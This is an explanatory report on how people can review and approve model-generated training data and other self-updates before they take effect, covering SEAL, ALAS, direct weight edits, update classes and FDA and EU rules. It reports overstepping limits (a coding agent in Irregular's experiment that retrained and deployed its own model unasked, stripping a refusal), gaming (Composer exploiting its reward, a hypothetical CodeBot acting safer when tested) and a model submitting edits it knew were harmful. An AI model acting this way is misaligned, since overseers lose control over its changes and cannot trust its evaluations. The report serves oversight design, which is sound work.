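# Human review of model-generated training data before self-updates are applied

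## Models that write their own training data, and the proposal that people approve it first

A large language model's responses depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. People usually collect, write or select the training material, but in self-training the model produces some or all of it. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a system that answers questions about sports data, describes how self-training has expanded over the years. Early methods such as STaR generated answers with the model, filtered out the poor ones and trained the same model on the rest. Later methods took the training signal from the model's own judgments or from self-play. Some recent research agents choose the data, the training method and the settings together.

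A self-edit is training data, sometimes with training settings, that a model writes for its own next update. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) notes that the research method SEAL works this way. A self-update is any lasting change to a model that the model itself proposed or produced.

Automated training can amplify a model's biases, exploit weak spots in the tests and contaminate the data, which is why *Sports Agent* calls independent verification essential. A person could do this verification. Under a rule of pre-approval, no update takes effect until someone has accepted it. The most obvious way to decide is data review, in which a person reads the data the model would be trained on. The value of pre-approval depends on whether people can tell from a proposed update how it will change the model's behavior, and whether they can keep doing so when updates are frequent.

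### Weights, checkpoints and the frozen model

Each connection in a neural network has a weight that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's introduction from early 2026, explains that the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network gives useful outputs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a comparatively small dataset and produces a new checkpoint.

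Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper variant that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and says its file size is about that of one short phone video. Adapters are poorly suited to turning a model into something entirely different, just as sticky notes are poorly suited to turning a cookbook into a manual on another subject. They appeal to reviewers because an operator can detach them later.

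*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the cycle that most models in use go through: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers train the model, stop changing its weights, test the resulting checkpoint and deploy that same checkpoint. They update it later in separate rounds, each with a new evaluation. The rest of the cycle depends on the freeze, because keeping the weights fixed means that the evaluation results also apply to the model people use.

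A chatbot can remember a user's name while its weights stay frozen, because it looks up notes in a separate store. An operator can delete a harmful document from the store, but nobody has a reliable method for removing one harmful pattern from the weights.

Developers also have a technical reason to keep models frozen. New training tends to overwrite what a model has already learned, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives this as the reason current language models are largely static.

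### What changes when a model goes on learning in use

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system is deployed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how this affects evaluation. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default, so it passes. After release, its weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

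Over six months CodeBot talks with many security researchers and learns a lot about attacking software, though nobody intended to teach it this. Users also object to its refusals, often for honest reasons, because they are professional testers or developers trying to get work done. If the updates favor whatever satisfies users, each one makes CodeBot slightly less likely to refuse. It may also learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test. By the end the original evaluation "described a model that no longer exists". This can happen without an attacker because the updates change the same weights that hold CodeBot's refusal training, and nothing protects that training. Goemans and colleagues add a case in which a malicious user deliberately feeds the model poisoned data.

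Testing the model again and again is a natural reply, but it has a cost of its own. If the model learns from everything it meets, it learns from the tests too, and may get better at passing them without getting any safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists four other responses and considers none of them fully developed:

- Drift bounds would keep a deployed model within some measurable distance of the state that evaluators tested, and would trigger a new evaluation when it strayed too far.
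- Update logs would record what the model learned in use, so that investigators could later work out how its behavior changed.
- Separation of stable and changeable parts would put safety behavior in components that learning in use cannot touch.
- Continuous certification would replace a single approval with ongoing monitoring, and give regulators a view of the model's behavior in real time.

All four let learning continue and try to confine it or keep track of it. Pre-approval is more conservative because it freezes the model again and holds each change until somebody has looked at it.

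CodeBot is a thought experiment and does not show how fast a real model would drift. The closest system in use is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described its method, which it calls real-time reinforcement learning, in March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each round begins with billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software converts the users' reactions into a reward signal, and training adjusts all the weights to increase the reward. Automatic tests then check for regressions. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live, as often as every five hours.

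Composer keeps the old cycle and runs it very fast. In a comparison on live users, the method raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues describe no stage at which a person reads the data, and at that volume no team could read more than a small fraction of it between releases. A person asked to approve every release would also face approval fatigue, in which people check requests less carefully because they must approve so many, most of them harmless.

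### Where a person could stand

Between the first idea of an update and its effects on users there are five points at which a person could step in.

1. The decision to train. Somebody asks whether changing the weights is the right remedy at all, when a new prompt or a note in memory might do.
2. The data. Somebody reads what the model would train on, along with the settings for the run, before the run starts.
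3. The candidate checkpoint. Engineers carry out the training in isolation and test the model that results while the old one stays in service.
4. The release. Somebody with the authority to refuse decides whether the candidate replaces the current model.
5. The time after release. Operators watch the new model and, if it misbehaves, return to an earlier checkpoint, which is called rollback.

People tend to overlook the decision to train because it looks like a technical detail. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, shows what can happen when nobody guards that decision. Researchers asked a coding agent to fix an application that was giving users wrong answers. Without being asked to train anything, the agent retrained the language model behind the application, which was also the model behind the agent itself, and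 put the new version into service.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for agents that learn from the people they work for, delays the same decision. Human corrections first go into a memory that changes the agent's behavior within hours but leaves its weights alone, so operators can undo everything. The system uses the corrections for fine-tuning only once enough have accumulated, and each weight update can then be traced to a particular human correction or decision. The proposal does not specify how many corrections are enough.

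In most research systems, software does the checking at these points. In *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), a typical example, an agent picks a strategy, prepares training data and settings to carry it out, and tries the preparation on a small set of real samples. It compares the content and format of those samples with what the strategy requires and corrects any mismatches before the full training run starts. Further automatic checks on the candidate guide the next choice of strategy, and a log links every attempt, including failures, to its data, settings and results. A human reviewer could be added with little redesign, since the system already pauses before training and keeps the necessary records.

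### Why review would begin with the data, and why that may not be enough

The main reason to review at the data stage is that people can read text but not weights. A mid-sized open model has about 27 billion weights, and looking at them tells a reader almost nothing about what the model will do. Training examples are written in ordinary language or code, so a reviewer can question a line or delete it. Rejecting data at this stage wastes little work because the training run has not happened yet. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) argues that when robots generate their own training experience, handing judgment from people to the machine is easier to manage if what it generates is transparent, such as a reward function written in code, than if it is something like a sample from an image-generating model. Most training data that language models write for themselves is closer to the transparent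 kind.

Human review would also restore the quality assurance that is lost when self-training removes human supervision. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) notes this loss and uses two automatic filters instead. The first has the model solve its own question again in a fresh context, without the material it used to write the question, and drops the item if the answer changes. The second drops questions that the model can already solve. These are sensible tests of whether an item is sound and worth training on, but they don't test whether the model should learn it at all, which a person could judge.

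Reviewers may be able to read training data without being able to predict how it will change the model. CodeBot's refusals gradually weakened through exchanges that were mostly legitimate individually, and a reviewer reading them in order might have approved nearly all of them.

Composer is a real example. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by making a broken call on a task it would probably fail, and training reinforced the habit. Someone reading the remaining examples would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the ones with invalid calls had been removed. Composer also gradually began asking clarifying questions when it should have made risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Each question might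 have seemed reasonable to someone reading it alone. Jackson and colleagues found this problem when monitoring showed that the rate of edits was falling, and they changed the reward.

Both are side effects, changes in behavior outside the subject of the training data, or at least outside what anyone meant it to teach. Researchers have documented stranger side effects, including emergent misalignment, in which training on data with a narrow flaw leads to bad behavior in many areas, and subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that does not mention it.

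Some self-updates involve no training data for a person to review. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an open model of 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, without any training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen math problems by 6.6 points. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or badly damaged themselves. The 27-billion-weight model wrote a short rationale and some code at each step, which would give a reviewer a record of the session. But the update itself consists of altered numbers, so a rule requiring approval of training data would not cover it.

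### How things stand in late 2026

Most widely used systems still run on frozen models, and Composer is the clearest exception. Adapters are routine, and Google's commercial platform lets customers fit them to its Gemini models. The more ambitious schemes are still research, much of it recent. *On-Policy Self-Training* and *ImproveAnyTask* date from October 2026, and Fan and colleagues' direct weight edits and *The Frontier Must Grow* followed in November. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, a small model proposed its own problems, a code interpreter supplied the answers, and accuracy on a fresh exam roughly doubled. A control experiment in the same paper did not show that the gain came from the loop itself rather than from the data it produced.

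The call for human approval predates most of this work. In March 2024, leading scientists meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on a red line that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS lists the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the signatories. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) does not specify what the approver should examine, or at which stage.

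A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Drawing on a workshop of 20 experts, they recommended that developers inspect the data their models train on and have tools to detect unauthorized training runs. They also advised against relying on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. This advice applies directly to any plan to have another model review the training data.

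In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. The revised bill adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor by itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026), from the same month, gives a detailed design for approval in one small system. The system scans code for security flaws on the user's own computer and uses a language model to explain the findings. Its improvement loop, which Ghifiardi and Rachman have not yet run, is automatic up to a gate, where a review board must approve any new model before it reaches users. Scripts or an AI controller may propose changes but have no access to the held-out test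 data, which an independent evaluator keeps. No board member may be the sole reviewer of their own research. Experts also check samples of the feedback that the loop learns from.

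## Find out what kind of update is proposed and what there is to read

A reviewer first needs to know what kind of self-update is proposed, because that determines what to ask for and how much it will reveal. Self-updates differ greatly in how much they give a review board to examine. An update may be a changed sentence in a file, a thousand generated training documents, a learning rate, or a short program that alters the weights directly.

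### Updates written as text

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, and much of that software can change while the model's weights stay frozen. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), by the research group Aether, lists five parts of an agent that can undergo lasting changes during use: the weights, the context window (the text available to the model when it answers), the memory store, the program that runs the model, and the tools it can call. Many coding agents already learn without changing their weights by keeping notes about a project in files with names like CLAUDE.md or SKILL.md and consulting them in later sessions.

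Such files are the easiest self-updates to review. A reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line, as programmers do with code, then delete a sentence or restore the earlier file. But Aether points out that a memory store can also hold neural activations, which are numbers from inside the model and no more readable than weights, so it helps to ask which kind of memory a system uses.

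Aether's later post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives safety reasons for keeping learning in text. An update is legible if people can read what changed, and bounded if it cannot move the agent arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. Text updates tend to be both. If an agent has picked up a goal that nobody gave it, the goal may show in its notes, and an operator can restore the tested model by deleting them. A filter can also check what the agent retained. When learning goes into the weights, a filter can check only the incoming material, which an attacker can supply in pieces so that no single piece stands out.

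The same post acknowledges that text also has a weakness, because an agent whose learning is stored in files can copy those files, along with any goals they contain, to another agent without stealing any weights.

Restoring an old file does not always restore the old behavior. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this with an agent whose self-description called for careful answers that admit uncertainty. Tallam changed the description to favor short, decisive answers. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and chose which of these exchanges to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory alone. A second model scored the agent's answers to five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The decisiveness score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the edited description and 5.4 after the original was restored, so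 about two-thirds of the increase remained.

Five tasks and one AI judge are weak evidence for the exact fraction, but the pattern is still instructive. While the edited description was in force, the decisiveness score was 7.0 with or without the memory, so someone testing the agent then could easily have concluded that the stored exchanges were harmless. Clearing the memory as well would have returned the agent to its starting state, since its weights never changed. The practical lesson is to review and roll back all of an agent's text together, including whatever it has stored.

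Tallam also proposes a rough score for how much oversight each layer of an agent demands:

load = (rate of change × influence on behavior × difficulty of reversal) ÷ visibility

With values Tallam guessed for illustration, the formula scores the self-description at 0.02, memory at 0.61 and weights at 0.90. It shows why a file that changes every day can be less of a worry than weights that change once a month.

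### Whether text can hold enough

Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* gives a reason to doubt that restricting a system to storing what it learns as text would work, even if text is much easier to oversee. Byrnes distinguishes information, which a system can look up, from knowledge, which includes the concepts needed to make sense of what it looks up. He argues that no collection of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert in some field, and that such open-ended learning requires changes to the weights.

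In the discussion below the post, Byrnes imagines developers training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then placing several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not build on the ideas in them. A language model produces each fragment of text in one pass through a fixed number of layers. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication, and one pass may not have enough layers to work all this out from nothing. The model can write itself notes, but on the next pass it will understand them no better than it understood the textbooks.

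One commenter objected that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, so that later passes grasp a new concept quickly. The commenter also suggested that AI systems might fully automate AI research without any learning as deep as reinventing linear algebra. Nobody has run an experiment to test this. Another post, *When Memories Get Good*, argues that long contexts and good memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Aether favors text on safety grounds, but it sees a strong case that some parts of effective learning need weight updates, and it worries that agents confined to text might lose out to competitors.

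The disagreement matters less to a reviewer than it seems to, because Byrnes is concerned with whole new fields of knowledge. A customer's preferences, a project's naming rules or a revised refund policy are information in Byrnes's sense, and a proposal to train such things into a system's weights should have to include a reason why a note would not be enough.

### SEAL: training data that the model writes for itself

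When an update changes the weights through training, the reviewer mainly reads the training data. In SEAL, a method from MIT, the model writes this data itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of studying the originals.

SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop the model receives some material, C, such as a short article. It writes a self-edit, SE, and software fine-tunes the model on it:

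θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ is the current weights, SFT is supervised fine-tuning (training the model to reproduce given text), and θ′ is the resulting weights. The updated model then takes a test, τ, on the material.

The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits, with the aim of maximizing the expected reward, r(SE, τ, θ), over many pieces of material and many self-edits. In the basic version, r is 1 if training on the self-edit improves the test result and 0 if not. Software collects the rewarded self-edits and fine-tunes the model to write more like them. Zweiger and colleagues first tried two more elaborate reinforcement learning methods, but found the training unstable.

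Their main experiment tested whether a model with about 7 billion weights could learn facts from encyclopedia-style passages. They asked the model to list implications of each passage, trained it on the passage and the list, and then asked it questions without showing it the passage. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers.

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
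|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before any reward | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own implications, after two rounds of reward (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The rise from 33.5% to 47.0% is large, and by the end the small model wrote slightly better lessons for itself than GPT-4.1 wrote for it. But not all of the improvement came from the reward. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, accuracy reached 49.4% without any reward training. Two rounds of reward training then raised it to 55.6%.

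This is the easiest form of weight update to review, because the self-edit is a list of plain statements and a person can check each one against the passage it came from. In the example that Zweiger and colleagues print, the reward made the self-edits longer and more detailed, so reviewers can have more to read as the method improves.

Nobody made such a check in the experiment, and the reward doesn't include one, since it measures only accuracy on the test. Each evaluation passage came with about five questions. If rewards rest on so few questions, a false or slanted statement in a self-edit won't lower the reward unless one of them touches on it, and a statement that makes the model ruder or less cautious won't lower it at all. A high reward is therefore evidence that the model learned the tested facts but not that the rest of the self-edit is sound, and a reviewer should read it with that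 in mind.

SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage, which limits where it can be used. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model might write these questions itself while it still has the passage in view. That would make the method far more widely usable, but a reviewer would then have to read the questions as well as the data, because the same model would have written both.

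### Self-edits that are only settings

SEAL's other application leaves much less to read. Zweiger and colleagues used visual puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of a grid changing and apply it to a new grid. A model with about a billion weights trained briefly on variations of each puzzle's examples before attempting the answer. The self-edit was a form specifying how to do this training, with four yes-or-no choices about which variations to generate, which parts of the text to train on, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes through the data.

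The model had instructions to return only the completed form, so a reviewer would see something like a learning rate of 0.0001 and two passes, with no reason given for either. Whether those are good values depends on the model, the data and the other settings. An expert could spot an absurd number, but would have to run the training and look at the result to find out whether a plausible one is good.

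After reward training, 72.5% of the model's forms led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it. The test covered only eight puzzles with five forms each, so 72.5% represents 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all eight with a configuration designed by people. The result shows that a model can learn to choose its own training settings from a reward alone, though the reward in this experiment also included a limit on the number of training steps to reduce computation.

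The training settings are part of the update, so a reviewer should see them even when the data is readable. Depending on the settings, training on the same hundred sentences can barely change a model or overwrite much of what it knew. When tuning the passage experiment, Zweiger and colleagues tried learning rates that differed by a factor of 20 and between 1 and 20 passes through the data.

### Trial updates and lasting updates

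A claim that a system "updates itself hundreds of times" can mean very different things. SEAL's passage experiment, for example, had two rounds, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage, for a total of 500 self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues trained on each self-edit three times with different random seeds to reduce the influence of chance, which made 750 trial updates a round and 1,500 in all. Each trial update took roughly 30 to 45 seconds, and a round took about six hours on two data-center GPUs.

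Each of these trial updates trains a detachable adapter, which the system needs only while it scores the model on the questions. For each passage, the best of the five self-edits goes into a training set, so each round ends with 50 examples and one lasting update to the model that writes self-edits. The 1,500 trials lead to two lasting updates.

A person could read all 100 of the winning self-edits. But these examples teach the model how to write training data, so their effects appear later, in the self-edits it writes for passages that no reviewer has seen yet. The volume can be large. Zweiger and colleagues' test with 200 passages combined five self-edits for each passage, or 1,000 generated documents, in one training run. The discarded self-edits are worth keeping too, because comparing the winner with the four losers is the most direct way to see what gets rewarded.

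Lasting updates also affect each other. Zweiger and colleagues had the model update itself after each passage in a series, then retested it on all the earlier passages. Its performance on those passages gradually declined as the edits accumulated, though it never collapsed. The reward had no term to discourage this catastrophic forgetting, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for losses on earlier tasks. Without one, every self-edit could be accurate, well written and good for its own test score while the model got worse at what it had learned before. A reviewer couldn't detect that loss by reading the newest self-edit, so they need the list of earlier updates and fresh results on the tests for those updates.

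### ALAS: training data from the web, with filters

SEAL starts from a passage that someone supplies, while the system in *ALAS* (Atreja, 2025) also finds the material. A person names a subject, such as recent versions of Python. An agent then lists topics, searches the web, and writes questions and answers with links to its sources. A commercial service fine-tunes the model on these questions and answers. Another model grades the fine-tuned model's answers, and a second round of training pairs each wrong answer with the preferred one to correct mistakes. The agent then revises its list of topics and repeats the process.

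ALAS keeps unusually good records for a reviewer. The first round on Python had ten topics with ten questions each, few enough to read in full. Every example lists the addresses of its sources and the time of retrieval, so a person can check an answer against the page it came from. The correction round leaves pairs of answers, and a reviewer should read both, since training pushes the model towards one and away from the other. ALAS also has a dry-run mode that plans the topics and writes the data without training on them. Atreja intended it as a way to validate the plan with few resources, but it is also a natural point for a person to review the data.

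Several automatic filters stand between the web and the model:

- A format check confirms that each item has a question, an answer, a category and plausible links.
- Near-duplicate questions and unusually long examples drop out, and the categories stay roughly balanced.
- Pattern matching and a small classifier look for unsafe content and personal information, which the system then edits or removes.
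- A blocklist excludes citations to sites known for low quality.
- A new checkpoint replaces the current one only if accuracy rises by at least one percentage point and no protected topic gets worse by more than a set amount.

Most of these filters check the form of the data, and none establishes that an answer is true or that the cited page supports it. Atreja lists fact-checking and agreement between sources as future work and names poisoned data as a risk.

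In ALAS, people review a 5% sample of the AI judge's grading to calibrate it, but they don't check the training data. When a proposal mentions human review, it helps to ask exactly what people reviewed, because checking the grading can reveal a biased judge and still miss a false fact that appears in both the training data and the reference answers.

Atreja reports that accuracy on questions about recent Python versions rose from about 15% to 90% after two rounds, and on recent security flaws from 10% or less to about 85%. These figures should be read with caution because the paper has a single author and still contains an unfilled placeholder, "XX% → YY%", where a result should be. The text also describes the test questions as separate from the training questions, but the pseudocode passes the training data to the evaluator. If the tests did reuse that data, they would reward memorization.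 The design is more useful here than the figures because it shows an update that comes with its sources.

### How self-training moved the reviewer's problem

Both systems belong to a line of work that began with methods such as STaR (2022), which used known answers to filter the reasoning a model wrote for its own training. ReST-EM, the method used in SEAL's outer loop, follows the same cycle of generating many attempts, keeping those that earn a reward, fine-tuning on them and repeating. A reviewer of such an update reads worked solutions whose final answers match an answer key, though some may have reached those answers through bad reasoning.

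In 2024, self-rewarding models replaced the answer key with the model's own judgment, so the reviewer has to examine the model's standards as well as its answers. Zweiger and colleagues think such methods are limited by the model's current ability to evaluate, and prefer to have it learn from outside material. SEAL let the model decide the form of its training data and, in the puzzle experiment, how the training runs. People have supplied less of the update over time, so a reviewer has to check more of it.

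### Changing the weights without training data

The 27-billion-weight model that edited itself, introduced earlier, used no training data. Fan and colleagues gave the model its graded answers to practice math problems and a programming session in which it could read and change its weights, with all training functions turned off. The model could run itself 20 times per session to test changes. Its main failing was easy to see, since many answers ran on until they hit the length limit and nearly all the answers it finished were correct.

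In one session the model compared its internal activity on 20 answers that finished and 20 that did not. The average difference between the two groups gave it a direction, u, in the space of its internal states. It then weakened by 5% whatever two of its weight matrices contributed along that direction:

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

W is a weight matrix, and u uᵀ W gives the part of its output along u. On 490 problems the model had never seen, with eight attempts at each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

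The gain of 6.6 points came from another set of eight sessions, which added a check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three, the best of which gained 6.6 points. A gain that large on 490 problems is very unlikely to be due to chance. The best edit simply raised one internal constant, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type.

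A reviewer of this update has no dataset to read, but can read the edit itself and the practice problems. The edit is a short program that names the weights it changes, so a person can confirm what it did, compare it with other edits and reverse it. The model did not train on the practice problems, but it used them to find and test its changes, and they determined what counted as an improvement. The program is easier to read than any training set, but a reviewer can learn less from it about how the model will behave. Neither the program nor the problems show how adding 0.5 to a constant throughout the model will affect its honesty or its willingness to refuse a harmful request.

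The session record can be more revealing. A smaller, 9-billion-weight model in the same family mostly added random noise to its later layers. It tested the changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not have shown a loss of accuracy. It wrote that its changes "made things worse or had no effect" and submitted them anyway. Accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. A person who couldn't interpret weights could have stopped that update by reading the session record.

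A log is less useful when the model's reasoning is sensible but partly wrong. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues corrupted one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, leaving the copy unable to solve anything. The intact model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also did the same to 19 healthy matrices. The repaired copy solved 33% of new problems, compared with 55% when only the change to the damaged matrix was applied. The program listed all 20 changes, but the harm from the 19 unnecessary ones became clear only when the resulting models were tested. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every new version a model makes of itself, for safety as well as for the task, and that a person confirm it before use.

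## Decide which updates need approval and what the approval covers

A review board can only examine the updates that reach it. In the experiment by Irregular mentioned earlier, the coding agent retrained the model that both it and the faulty application used, without submitting the update to anyone.

The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up. For example, it was supposed to turn a request for a new column showing each rating minus 1.09 into the matching kelp command. At the start, it got none of the held-out test queries right. Irregular asked the agent only to make the system handle such queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training software, the model's weights and the process for deploying a new model.

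Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They were less reliable at completing the whole update, but more skilled models will probably fail less often. Irregular gave the agent everything it needed, so this experiment doesn't show how often the same thing would happen in an ordinary company.

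Irregular also demonstrated two lasting effects. An updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original file, so deleting the file would not have helped. Self-modification also removed a refusal that a model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that ran on the shared model.

### Separate permissions for training and deployment

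Training and deploying models are both normal engineering work, and an agent may have good reasons for access to each. The problem in the experiment was the combination, which nobody had separately authorized. Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent's task includes changing the model, and on how people evaluate and approve the resulting model.

The simplest approach is to grant permission to train separately from permission to deploy. The first allows an agent to produce a candidate checkpoint in isolation, and the second allows somebody to put that checkpoint into service. An operator can enforce the separation with access rights. The agent can write to a training area, but the server loads models only from another location, where only the release board's account can write. Telling the agent not to deploy anything is weaker because it works only if the agent obeys.

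Permission to train needs limits too, because a candidate model trained on customer records may be able to repeat some of them even if nobody deploys it. The permission should name the data the agent may use, and the operator should protect the candidate as carefully as the records.

When one model has several jobs, permission to deploy should also specify which jobs it covers. An adapter that the server attached only for kelp requests might have fixed Irregular's application without changing the coding agent.

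### Four classes of update

A board that gives every update the same attention will waste most of it on changes that hardly matter. It makes more sense to sort updates into classes before anyone is waiting for a particular one.

| Class | What happens before release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic within a declared range | Software checks the update against limits that people approved earlier, and logs it | A coding assistant adds a project's naming rules to its notes |
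| Sampled review | People read a random part of the data and check the test results | An adapter teaches one team's query language from the company's own manual |
| Full review | People read all the data and the settings, test the candidate and sign for the release | New weights go to a model that serves every customer |
| Forbidden | The system rejects the update | An agent trains on the tests that will judge it, or changes its own access rights |

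The number of users matters because a small flaw in a widely shared model becomes a common flaw. Goemans and colleagues use the term monoculture for the risk that, if a few models dominate, their subtle faults will appear everywhere. Training an adapter for one team can do less damage than applying the same training to a model the whole company uses.

Whether an operator can remove the update separately matters almost as much. Removing an adapter or a note is quick, while rolling back the full weights also discards whatever the model has learned since. Removing an update does not undo the answers the model has already given with it, so easy removal justifies lighter review only when a bad answer would do little harm.

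Any data that shows the model declining a request, giving an opinion, describing itself or dealing with something dangerous should go to full review. This criterion can miss some updates, because training can weaken a refusal even when the data doesn't mention it. The class assigned from the data should therefore be provisional, and if the candidate does badly when engineers test it, the update should move to a stricter class.

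Outside data, such as web pages and users' messages, lets strangers contribute to the update. Reviewing a random sample is a poor defense against someone who plants harmful documents in that data. If an attacker has planted ten among 1,000 documents and a reviewer reads 50 at random, the reviewer has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them.

A small dataset or an inexpensive run is a poor reason to let an update pass more easily, because the update can still have a large effect. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation would have.

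The strictest answer should determine an update's class. If a board averaged the answers, an update that changes which requests the model refuses could get a light review because it reaches few people. The model that proposes an update should not classify it. Software can establish most of the relevant facts, including which weights would change, which services load them and where the data came from, and a person can settle the doubtful cases.

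A system could make a large change in twenty small steps, each within the range for automatic approval. This can happen without anyone intending it, as in the imaginary CodeBot example, where the model lost its refusals through a series of small updates. The limits should therefore apply to the total change since the last checkpoint that people fully reviewed, as well as to each update.

### Advance approval for medical devices

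Applying updates automatically depends on a range of changes described precisely enough for others to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to work out how to define such a range for medical devices. A manufacturer generally needs new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a scanner better than software that improves every few months. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, into law. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

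FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications sets out the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how the changed device should perform.
- The modification protocol gives the method for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the criteria for acceptance fixed beforehand. It covers the handling of data, retraining, evaluation and the update procedure.
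- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The August 2025 version, which FDA issued under the same title, keeps these parts. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the plan should contain a limited number of changes and specify whether each is manual or automatic, when it will happen and how widely it will apply. FDA counts a change as manual if any step needs human input, review or a decision. It calls automatic changes continuous learning, so it does not rule out updates that no person looks at individually.

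Before releasing a change, the manufacturer checks whether the plan describes it and whether the team has followed the protocol. If both are true, the manufacturer documents the change and releases it. If the plan doesn't describe the change, the ordinary rules apply. If the plan describes the change but the team deviated from the protocol, the manufacturer will probably need a new application. A failed retraining run, or a result below the acceptance criteria, can count as a deviation. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is, and FDA can have a device seized or seek an injunction if a manufacturer deviates from an authorized plan.

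The FDA wants test data that the algorithm has never seen in training, that is independent of the training data, and that generally comes from different sites. A plan that lets a self-training model generate both its training data and its test data would not meet that standard.

Another detail of FDA's rules for change control plans prevents gradual drift. Many medical devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already authorized. If the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A modified version can be used for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application. A review board could likewise compare the model after each automatic update with the last fully reviewed checkpoint.

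The method suits medical devices better than models that write their own training data. A device usually has a defined task, and its manufacturer can specify in advance what will change and how to measure the result. For a self-training model, the plan can fix the subject, the permitted sources, the amount of data and the range of settings, but it can't describe the training content, which the model hasn't written yet. Acceptance tests would also have to cover behavior far from the subject of the training, which a manufacturer of scan-reading software has less reason to worry about. The automatic class should therefore start narrow, and a board should widen it only after full reviews of similar updates have found no problems.

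### What the EU AI Act requires of systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act has a form of advance approval for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Most ordinary chatbots and coding assistants fall outside these rules.

Under Article 43(4), the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This assessment establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

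This is close to the American plan, but for most stand-alone high-risk systems the provider does the assessment itself. A company that sets the range and approves it has an incentive to make it wide.

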